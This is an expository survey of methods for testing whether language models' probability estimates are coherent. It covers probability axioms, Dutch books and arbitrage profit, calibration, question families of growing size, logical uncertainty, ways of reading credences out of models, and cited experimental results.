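# Checking language model credences for coherence across families of problems of growing size

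## Credences, coherence and families of questions

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. It can reply with a probability when asked how likely a stock is to rise tomorrow, or how likely it is that the third digit of 4,173 × 8,269 is a 5. The probability that a model assigns to a claim is its *credence* in that claim. Researchers can take the number the model states, look up the probabilities it computes for each possible next word, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Each method is a *readout*, and readouts can disagree. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a commercial model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. In one example from its documentation, Jev returned 0.22 when asked for a single probability, but gave "yes" a probability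 of 0.01 when the same question offered the options yes and no.

The usual way to judge a credence is to find out whether the claim is true. We can't do that yet for future events, and for many other claims it takes too much work. But we can also compare credences with each other, without knowing the right answers. For example, the same documentation contained a question and its negation with credences that summed to 1.19, whereas in any probability distribution the two must sum to 1.

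### The axioms and their consequences

A set of credences is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Such a distribution gives a weight of zero or more to each combination of true and false that the claims allow, and the weights total 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the combinations in which it is true. "It will rain" and "it will be windy" allow four combinations, while "it will rain" and "it will stay dry" allow only two, because exactly one of them must be true.

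Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state the same idea as two axioms. Writing P(A) for the credence in A:

- If A is certain (for them, a theorem of a chosen mathematical theory), then P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences also have to lie between 0 and 1. Most tests researchers run on language models come from a few short consequences of these axioms.

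*Negation.* A and not-A exclude each other, and "A or not-A" is certain, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

*Monotonicity.* If A implies B, then P(B) is at least P(A), because P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A). For example, rain tomorrow cannot be more probable than rain or snow tomorrow. Two claims that imply each other must therefore get equal credences, however different their wording.

Under the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the credence in B supposing A is true. If a model's credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in wind given rain, its credence in both must be 0.3 to be coherent. Multiplying P(A) by P(B) is correct only when A and B are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

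Even if A and B are not independent, the axioms limit the probability of "A and B" to a range. By monotonicity, it cannot exceed the smaller of P(A) and P(B). It also cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1, because the probability of "A or B" would then exceed 1.

A set of credences can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. Kato cites an audit of Jev in which credences in three mutually exclusive labels, each asked about separately, summed to 1.14 on average. If each label gets 0.38, any two sum to 0.76, which is coherent, but all three sum to more than 1, which is not.

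### Betting against a set of credences

Coherence can also be defined through bets. Credences are coherent if no bettor can guarantee a profit by trading against them. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "this customer wants a refund" and 0.49 to the negation. For each claim, the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, at a price equal to its credence. A bettor sells the model one ticket on each claim for a total of $1.19. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 19 cents whether or not the customer wants a refund. If the credences had summed to 0.90, the bettor could have bought both tickets from the model and made 10 cents.

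A set of bets that wins in every case is a *Dutch book*. The two tickets stake a total of $2, so the sure gain is 9.5 cents per dollar staked. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) call the largest sure gain per dollar staked the arbitrage profit and use it to measure incoherence. For bigger sets of claims, they find the best bets with a linear program. They rely on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences in a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

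Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this makes incoherence irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person with incoherent credences can decline to bet, and that someone who takes the other side of the same bets has a sure gain instead of a sure loss. These objections matter less when the bets are only a way to measure incoherence. Nobody trades with the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, and the "profit" is a distance. It equals the smallest limit on how far each credence can move that still lets the whole set become coherent. In the refund example, lowering both credences by 0.095 is enough.

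### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar show how little coherence requires with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% tomorrow. The forecaster assigns credence 1 to every claim that follows from this prediction and 0 to every claim that contradicts it. No bettor can build a Dutch book against these credences, but the forecasts are still terrible. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between credence and outcome, runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. If a stock falls, this forecaster scores 1 on "the stock will rise".

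*Calibration* is agreement between credences and frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given a credence of 70% are true. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still carry little information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal the base rate of 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one claim in a hundred comes true, and perfectly coherent, since the credences sum to 1. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% claims comes true, but has the better (lower) Brier score, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099. The informed forecaster's credences are also slightly incoherent if the figures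 are taken literally, since they sum to 97.5%. They are more useful because they have more sharpness, which is the information content of the predictions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration term and a sharpness term.

A forecaster who always states the base rate can be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three labels fits each document, and the forecaster gives a probability for each label and for its negation. For every document, three of the six claims are true, so the base rate is 50% and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 is calibrated. But the probabilities of the three labels then sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Kato gives an example in which the answers to each question are calibrated separately. In a weather version of it, it rains on half of all days, and the forecaster gives the correct 0 or 1 for "will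 it rain?" every day but always gives 0.5 for "will it stay dry?". Both sets of answers match their frequencies, but the two probabilities never sum to 1, so they are incoherent every day.

Calibration implies coherence on average. If the answers to each question are calibrated, the average credence in each claim equals the frequency with which it is true, and frequencies obey the probability axioms. So if the average credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.1 over a thousand documents, at least one of the two sets of answers must be miscalibrated, and we can know this without any correct labels. Coherence does not imply calibration, however, and Kato describes the result as "not refuted" when a forecaster passes every consistency check.

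Real models can also look well calibrated while their credences are incoherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, although the methods used to estimate that confidence looked well calibrated. Common interventions that reduced calibration error left these coherence violations unchanged.

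### Indexed families

An *indexed family* is a sequence of questions of the same form, numbered by a size n. Three examples show how the same logical relation can hold throughout a family.

In the first family, the model gives its credence that a chosen digit of the product of two n-digit numbers is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one of these ten claims is true, so the credences must sum to 1 for every n. The work needed to find the digit grows with n. The schoolbook method takes n² single-digit multiplications, which is 9 for three-digit numbers and 10,000 for hundred-digit ones.

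In the second family, n is the number of claims joined by "and". The conjunction of the first n + 1 claims implies the conjunction of the first n, so the credence must not rise as claims are added. But the range of permitted credences widens. If every claim has credence 0.95, the credence in a conjunction of ten must be between 0.50 and 0.95, while for twenty claims it can be anything from 0 to 0.95. If the claims are also independent, the correct values are about 0.60 and 0.36. This check is therefore less strict for long conjunctions than for short ones. To make it stricter, a tester has to ask for the conditional credences too and apply the product rule.

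The third family consists of forecasts over n days. Andrews and Sarkar divided each day's return on a stock into four ranges, so one day has 4 possible outcomes and four days have 256. They asked about single days and combinations of days. The credence that the stock rises on the first day must equal the credence that it rises on both days plus the credence that it rises on the first but not the second. Their sets of questions are nested, so every question in the two-day set appears again in the three-day set, along with new ones that link the third day to the others.

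### Logical uncertainty

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic or computation has already settled but which the reasoner has not worked out. For example, a model without a calculator may be as unsure of the third digit of a product as it is of tomorrow's stock price, even though the digit is already determined. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a standard illustration, the digit of π in position 10^100. The digit is not random, but nobody has the computing power to find it, and a credence of about 1/10 for each possible digit seems right. Similarly, for a large number N that one has not yet tested for divisors, a reasonable credence that it is prime is about 1/ln(N), or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

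The probability axioms don't allow uncertainty about the result of a computation that finishes. A true statement about the result is a theorem, because writing out the steps proves it, and the first axiom requires a credence of 1 in every theorem. Suppose a model gives 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits in the middle of a long product. The ten credences sum to 1, as they should, but one of the ten claims is a theorem and the other nine are refutable, so the only fully coherent answer is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. A bettor who has done the multiplication can buy a bet on the true claim for 10 cents and collect a dollar. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*, because a coherent reasoner already knows every logical consequence of everything it is certain of.

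For a single multiplication the only obstacle is time, but larger sets of claims pose harder problems. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, recalls that deciding whether credences in a finite set of logically connected claims are coherent is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computer program can have coherent credences over all the sentences of arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each question. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain that if every arithmetical truth must get probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. Such a formula would single out the true sentences, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula can do. If certainty is required only about what is provable, the probabilities can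 be defined but still not computed.

*Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, by Skipper and Bjerring, surveys several attempts to weaken the demand that credences be coherent. Daniel Garber limits the reasoner to the vocabulary of one problem and allows uncertainty about whether A entails B. Ian Hacking counts only the implications that the person is in a position to recognise. Ellery Eells objected that Garber's small vocabulary still yields logical truths too complicated for anyone to be certain of, and that Hacking's account counts a person as rational if they fail to notice even a blatant incoherence. Skipper and Bjerring want an intermediate standard that depends on what a reasoner can infer with limited resources.

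Anyone testing a language model has to settle the same question in practice when choosing which relations to enforce. A *consistency check* is one known logical relation between questions, together with the condition it imposes on their credences. A model can respect the relation "exactly one of these ten digits is correct" without multiplying anything. "The digit is 5" is also a logical fact about the question, but enforcing it amounts to marking the answer against a key. A reasoner with limited time can satisfy checks of the first sort, and theories of inductive coherence and logical induction turn this idea into a requirement on whole families of questions in the limit.

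### Why use a family instead of separate pairs

Garrabrant and colleagues point out a loophole in judging claims one by one. A program could give arbitrary credences to a claim about a computation until it had time to run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1. Its credence in every such claim would end up correct, even if it never gave sensible credences to claims it had not yet worked out. They therefore also require credences to reflect patterns across claims. Suppose a computation f returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever on each input n. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" exclude each other for every n, and a reasoner can notice this without running f. The program's credences in the two claims should therefore come to sum to at most 1 before it can compute f(n).

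A single pair of questions cannot distinguish a model that follows the pattern from one that remembers the answer. Most models have seen 12 × 7 in their training text, and memorization is enough to make their certainty about 84 coherent. Memory does not help with twenty-digit numbers. If a model's credences for the ten possible values of a digit in the answer still sum to 1 for these numbers, the model has applied the relation to numbers it has never seen.

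Correct answers are also easy to get for small members of a family. A tester can compare credences with these answers, record how accuracy and coherence change together as n grows, and then measure coherence alone where correct answers are no longer available. Arithmetic is a good place to try the method because a computer can supply the product of a multiplication at any size a model could read. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and measured the coherence of the answers with no outcomes to score.

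Continuing the curve in this way assumes that coherence and accuracy will keep changing together, which they may not. Suppose a model multiplies correctly up to five digits but gives every candidate digit a credence of 0.1 from six digits on. Its credences always sum to 1, so the sum check shows no change. But its Brier score on the digit claims rises from 0 to 0.09, the score someone who knew nothing about the product would get.

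## Reading a probability out of a language model

To check whether a model's credences in ten possible digits sum to 1, a tester first needs a number for each credence. A language model computes probabilities for tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model is asked whether a claim is true, a probability of 0.75 for the token "Yes" is the probability that the reply starts with "Yes", which may not be the model's credence in the claim.

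### Three readouts

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the three common readouts with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

*Stated number.* The tester asks the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and takes the reply, say "75%", as the credence. If the question is open ("Who directed *Fight Club*?"), the model answers first, and the tester then asks in a follow-up message for the probability that the answer is right.

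In the token probability method, the tester asks the model whether the claim is true or false and looks up the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Some probability always goes to other words, so the usual formula is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). If "True" has 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the credence is 0.75.

*Repeated samples.* The tester asks the model many times, in separate conversations, who directed the film, and counts the answers. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the model's credence that he directed it is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, its credence in Fincher is 0.40. Replies that differ only in wording have to count as the same answer, so a second model usually groups them by meaning.

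### What each readout assumes

A probability that a model states is generated text. Matta and colleagues point out that it measures a credence only if the model can introspect accurately and express the result as a correct number. Keeling and Street add that the reply depends on a random draw, so the same model may state 75% on one run and 90% on the next. Averaging over runs removes some of this noise, but when Andrews and Sarkar averaged repeated stock forecasts, coherence improved only modestly. This suggests that random variation accounted for a small part of the incoherence they measured.

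Getting a credence in a claim from the probabilities of words requires a conversion rule. Keeling and Street consider three and reject them all. The simplest equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", but this leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". The second adds up the probabilities of all affirmative words, but irrelevant words such as "triangle" also get some probability, so the totals for yes and no fall short of 1. The third divides by the combined total for yes and no, as the formula above does. This makes the totals sum to 1 but ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which also express a degree of belief. It isn't clear how to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats such hedges as a separate signal, with its own mapping from words to numbers.

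Matta and colleagues state the assumption behind repeated sampling, which is that the frequency of each answer equals the model's credence in it. This could easily be false. A model that always gave its best guess would name Fincher in every sample, whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99. The frequencies also depend on settings that the tester chooses. One is the temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the leading answers. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.10. Another common setting excludes unlikely tokens altogether. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no exclusions, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training, but they find no positive reason to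 think that those frequencies are credences.

Sampling settings such as temperature can make coherent credences look incoherent. Suppose a model answers yes or no in one token, and its probabilities of "yes" at temperature 1 are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B given A, and 0.60 for A and B together. These obey the product rule, since 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Sampling at temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.90, 0.94 and 0.69. The product of the first two is now about 0.85 instead of 0.69, so the check fails even though the model has not changed. The negation check still passes, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" still sum to 1.

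### Disagreements between readouts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much a token readout depends on the surrounding text. They took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, kept each answer fixed, and computed its average token probability after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked the model for a best guess and its probability. Token probabilities after the bare question were too low for the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and those after the original prompt were too high in all 20. In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the stated probability looked better calibrated.

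Two readouts of the same model can also be incoherent in opposite directions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two credences should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average with token probabilities and by 0.122 with stated numbers. With token probabilities, the model mostly gave too little to "yes" and rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With stated numbers, it erred more often the other way, accepting both in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout. Question format can also matter, as it does for small models of the same Qwen family.

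### Do models have credences at all?

Some of these problems would be less puzzling if models had no credences to read out. Keeling and Street first ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident. The claim could be shorthand for a token probability, or for a number that is useful because it is calibrated. They think most researchers mean it literally, because many want to train honest models, and honesty requires a model's stated confidence to match its actual confidence. Calibration doesn't guarantee this match, because a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

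They then ask whether models have such credences, meaning internal states that help to cause behaviour, as credences do in people. They find this plausible but unproven. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so that activity carries information about truth. But this doesn't show that the model believes the sentence, or that its beliefs come in degrees. Finally, they argue that even if models have credences, current readouts may fail to track them.

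Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the weaker idea that a single hidden number per case can predict a model's behaviour. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a response to a bet. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and in the best of them one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the same choice was presented as a bet.

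This is good evidence that a stated number from a strong model carries information about its other answers, but it does not show that the number obeys the probability axioms. A decision only has to become more likely as the hidden number rises, whereas coherence depends on the numerical values themselves. If a model's credences were 0.7 and 0.3 but a readout returned their squares, their order would stay the same, but they would sum to 0.58 instead of 1. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a related test. If a model's choices track the truth more closely than its stated probabilities can explain, those probabilities are not the beliefs behind the choices.

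It is also unclear whether the model or a single conversation with it has the credence. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason before stating a probability, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which reasoning text the run produced. Asking related questions in separate conversations may therefore compare runs that have reached different conclusions. Matta and colleagues argue that this doesn't excuse incoherence, since a person asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another is still bound by the same rules of probability. I don't think that analogy settles the matter, but the inconsistency is real either way for anyone who combines answers from separate conversations.

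Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask which models ought to be coherent. They argue that the norms of rationality don't apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. The model's task is to match its training data, which contain contradictions. Beliefs, by contrast, are defective if they are false. A model can acquire such states if further training rewards truthful answers, although Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

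They argue that a model that aims at truth should also have coherent credences. They base this on James Joyce's theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better (lower) Brier score whatever turns out to be true. For example, credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation score 0.225 if the claim is true and 0.325 if it is false. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the scores to about 0.203 and 0.303.

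Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence as the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent or dissent, which is close to the third rule that Keeling and Street reject. They deliberately exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" so that testers can still check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. Under their definition, the values for "yes" and "no" sum to 1 within one question, but the credences in a claim and its negation need not sum to 1 when the tester asks about each separately. The definition also covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that lies. They add that incoherence is hard to interpret even in a truth-trained model, because it may come from faithfully learning contradictory text.

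### A test of three readouts

Matta and colleagues compared the readouts on three groups of measures. Structural measures check whether credences satisfy the probability axioms. Faithfulness measures check whether a credence stays the same when only the wording of the question or answer changes. Usefulness measures compare credences with the correct answers.

The main experiment used a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which answered each question 16 times at temperature 0.5. The 1,500 short factual questions came from the SimpleQA dataset. For each of these questions, the credences in the different answers the model had produced should sum to at most 1, and the paper measures how far the sum is from 1. Two-step questions came from MuSiQue, and reworded questions came from ParaRel.

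| Measure | Stated number | Token probability | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum over answers from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 by construction |
| Distance from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

A distance of about 5.1 means that the credences in competing answers summed to about 6.1. Seven different answers with a stated confidence of 0.87 each would give this total. The model rated each answer just after producing it, and its stated confidence was nearly certain each time. Kim and Kang similarly found that when they supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence hardly distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. With repeated sampling, the credence in each answer is its share of the samples. These shares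 always sum to 1, so the zero in the table isn't evidence that the model is coherent.

One question in the two-step dataset might ask who married the director of *Fight Club*. The logically easier version supplies the first step and asks who married David Fincher. With repeated samples, the model was more confident in its answer to the full question than to the easier one in 31.0% of cases.

Some of these cases may not be incoherent. A model that wrongly assigns a high probability to Tarantino having directed the film, and a high probability to the correct name for Tarantino's wife, can have a high credence in its answer to the full question and a low one in its answer about Fincher's wife. These credences could all come from one probability distribution. The test supplies the correct first step, so it counts this as a violation. The product-rule check has the same weakness. Sampling error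 can also reverse the order of two similar credences, because a share of 0.7 measured from 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.11.

Matta and colleagues also varied the model and the method, with 200 questions per task:

- **Model size.** Among Llama models, the average gap between rewordings rose from 0.252 at 1 billion parameters to 0.625 at 70 billion, although one passage in the paper describes smaller models as more sensitive. Violations on the easier questions were 14% at 3 billion parameters, 40% at 8 billion and 28% at 70 billion. The standard errors imply only about 14 to 39 usable questions per model, too few to show a trend.
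- **Preference training.** A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than its baseline (0.325 against 0.365), but its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and its product-rule error was 15% larger. The baseline's figures match those listed for Llama 3.3, which had already gone through instruction tuning, so this may not be a clean before-and-after comparison.
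- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step cut its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144 and its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. The gap between rewordings barely moved, from 0.498 to 0.488.
- **Number of samples.** Going from 4 samples to 16 lowered the calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339 and raised the gap between rewordings from 0.438 to 0.508. The paper takes this as evidence that the gap is not sampling noise. Part of the rise could be mechanical, because the most common of 4 answers has a share of at least 0.25, while with 16 samples it can be as low as 0.06.

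### Saturation

The stated numbers had a product-rule error of only 0.060 because nearly all of them were close to 1. If a model gives 1.0 to the full question and to each of its two steps, it satisfies the product rule, since 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0. If it also gives 1.0 to an easier question and to a rewording, it passes those checks too, because the easier question must get at least as high a credence as the original and the rewording must get the same one. This crowding of credences near 0 or 1 is called *saturation*. Matta and colleagues attribute the low inconsistency they found with saturated readouts to this effect, including 4.9% violations on the easier questions and an average gap of 0.025 between rewordings.

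Summing the credences for competing answers reveals saturation, because several answers at 1.0 add up to more than 1. Calibration reveals it on hard questions, where the model is often wrong. On easy questions that the model nearly always gets right, credences near 1 would look both calibrated and coherent. The small members of an indexed family are usually easy, so an apparent loss of coherence as n grows may only mean that the credences have moved away from 1, where the checks were too weak to detect incoherence.

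One remedy is to compare credences of similar size. Li and colleagues did this for Qwen and the commercial model Jev, keeping only the pairs in which both models gave similar probabilities to the unnegated statement. Jev's average negation error fell from 0.064 to 0.028, while the error for Qwen's token readout was still 0.257. Greater confidence therefore did not explain why Jev was more coherent.

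### What a failed check refutes

As Matta and colleagues make explicit, a failed check means that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the readout reports them inaccurately, or both. The check alone cannot determine which. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know what the model believes, or whether to fix the model or the method of asking, but not to someone who will act on the numbers, since they are unreliable in every case.

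A model can also pass a coherence check because of how the tester reads out its probabilities. If the tester asks which digit is correct and rescales the token probabilities of the ten digits, they will sum to 1 for numbers of any length, whatever the model believes. The sum tests coherence only if the tester asks about each digit in a separate question.

Rewording a question can help separate the two hypotheses, because an accurate readout of a stable belief should return the same number for both wordings. Matta and colleagues propose that if a readout passes this test and still violates the axioms, the beliefs are at fault. By that rule, their own results don't show which hypothesis is right. The repeated samples behind the 31% figure differed by 0.163 between rewordings, and the stated numbers were stable largely because they were saturated. Li and colleagues described the same event in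 two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's credences in the two differed by 0.060, about as much as its negation error of 0.064, so wording could account for much of that error. For Qwen's token readout, the difference was 0.106, well below its negation error of 0.293.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that a constant output would look perfectly stable under rewording, so a tester should also check that the number moves when the evidence changes. A readout can pass both tests and still distort every credence in the same way, as sampling at temperature 0.5 does in the example above. Repeating the check at several temperatures, or with another readout, can reveal such distortion. Using several wordings for each question, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) does, separates errors that vary with the wording from those that persist.

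## Measuring incoherence in a finite set of questions

A readout gives a tester one number per question. For a claim and its negation, the incoherence is how far the two numbers' sum is from 1. A set of fourteen related questions has many more relations to check. A tester who checks them one at a time needs a way to combine the results, and may still miss a relation that the model violates. De Finetti's theorem solves both problems for any finite set of questions. It states that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

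### Events, atoms and bets

Suppose a tester asks about n claims, which probability theory calls events, and gets the credences p₁, …, pₙ. An *atom* is a logically possible assignment of true or false to every event, and exactly one atom is correct. The *incidence matrix* M has Mᵢⱼ = 1 if event i is true in atom j, and Mᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their questions about stock returns. Let z be the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns. The last three columns of this table are the incidence matrix for three of the events.

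| Event | Model's credence | −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0 ≤ z < 1 | Any other z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a distribution gives atom j the weight πⱼ, the probability of event i is the sum of Mᵢⱼπⱼ over all the atoms. No choice of weights can produce the three credences in the table. The first two rows of the matrix add up to the third, so the first two credences should add up to the third as well, but 0.4000 + 0.3833 is only 0.7833.

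Now a bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event. A positive stake buys bᵢ $1 tickets on the event at the model's price of pᵢ each, and a negative stake sells them. If atom j turns out to be the real one, the bettor's profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The stakes form a Dutch book if this is positive for every atom. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that because de Finetti's theorem is an "if and only if", a model whose answers allow no Dutch book has passed every coherence test anyone could run on those answers.

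The theorem only separates coherent sets from incoherent ones. The size of a Dutch book's profit means nothing by itself, because doubling every stake doubles it. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books purely as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar instead cap the total stake at 1, which gives this formula:

arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

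This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The goal is to find the largest number t such that some permitted set of stakes earns at least t in every atom.

In the stock example, the best bets buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The bettor pays 0.7833/3 and receives 0.8167/3, and keeps the difference of about 0.011 because the ticket payouts cancel whatever happens to the stock. The model had answered fourteen questions about that day's return, and the best bets involved only these three, so they also show the tester which answers conflict.

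### Why the profit is a distance

In the refund example, the arbitrage profit equalled the largest gap between the stated credences and the nearest coherent ones. This holds for any finite set, and it is easy to prove that the profit cannot exceed the gap. Suppose some coherent credences q₁, …, qₙ all lie within d of the stated ones. If the atoms have the weights that produce q, the bettor's average profit is Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ). This is at most d, because the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average, so it is at most d. In the stock example, the credences 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 are coherent, up to rounding, and each is about 0.011 from the model's answer. So no bets can guarantee more than the 0.011 that the three bets above earn.

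To show that the bettor can always reach this limit, imagine a game. The bettor picks stakes, and an opponent who wants the profit to be small picks weights on the atoms. Letting the opponent mix atoms changes nothing, since an average of several profits is never below the smallest of them. The profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the weights. Each player also chooses from a bounded set that includes its own boundary and every mixture of two permitted choices. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem guarantees the same result whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first and picks weights that produce the credences q, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event where q and p differ most. The opponent will therefore choose the coherent q whose largest gap from p is smallest:

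arbitrage profit = min over coherent q of max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ|

De Finetti's theorem follows, because this distance is zero exactly when p is coherent. Dragonevskiy gives the same proof in a few lines and credits the result to earlier work. In 2002, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane measured incoherence by a normalized guaranteed loss. In 2015, De Bona and Finger showed that betting measures and distance measures coincide. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) also bases its measure on the smallest changes to the stated probabilities that make them consistent.

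The distance form shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. Rounding to four decimal places moves a credence by at most 0.00005, so it adds at most that much to the arbitrage profit. For a model that answers in whole percentages, the limit is 0.005.

The same excess in total credence gives a smaller arbitrage profit when more claims share it. If a claim and its negation get 0.55 each, the credences total 1.1 and the profit is 0.05. If the ten possible values of a digit get 0.11 each, the total is again 1.1, but the profit is only 0.01, because lowering each credence by 0.01 is enough to make them coherent. This matters when comparing checks with different numbers of claims.

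Adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and left out any question that linked them, the profit for the combined set was the larger of the two separate profits. The average of such maximums rises as stocks are added, even if the model is no worse at any single question. If each stock's profit is 0 or 0.02 with equal chance, independently of the other's, the average profit is 0.01 for one stock and 0.015 for two. When larger members of an indexed family come with more questions, an arbitrage profit that grows with n may therefore reflect only the number of questions. The tester can rule this out by holding that number fixed.

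### Prices that move

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) keeps the profit finite in another way. It treats the model's credences as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, an automated dealer that changes its prices as people trade. A trader's profit from moving the price of a claim from p to p′ is log p′ − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The measure of incoherence is the largest total profit a trader can guarantee over all the questions in a check.

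For a claim with credence a whose negation has credence c, the trader moves the two prices to a coherent pair, q and 1 − q. The total profit is then

- log(q/a) + log(q/(1 − c)) if the claim is true
- log((1 − q)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − q)/c) if it is false

Raising q increases the profit in the true case and reduces it in the false case, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for q and substituting gives

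−2 log( √(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c) )

For credences of 0.5 and 0.6 this is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as their threshold for failing a check, which corresponds to giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

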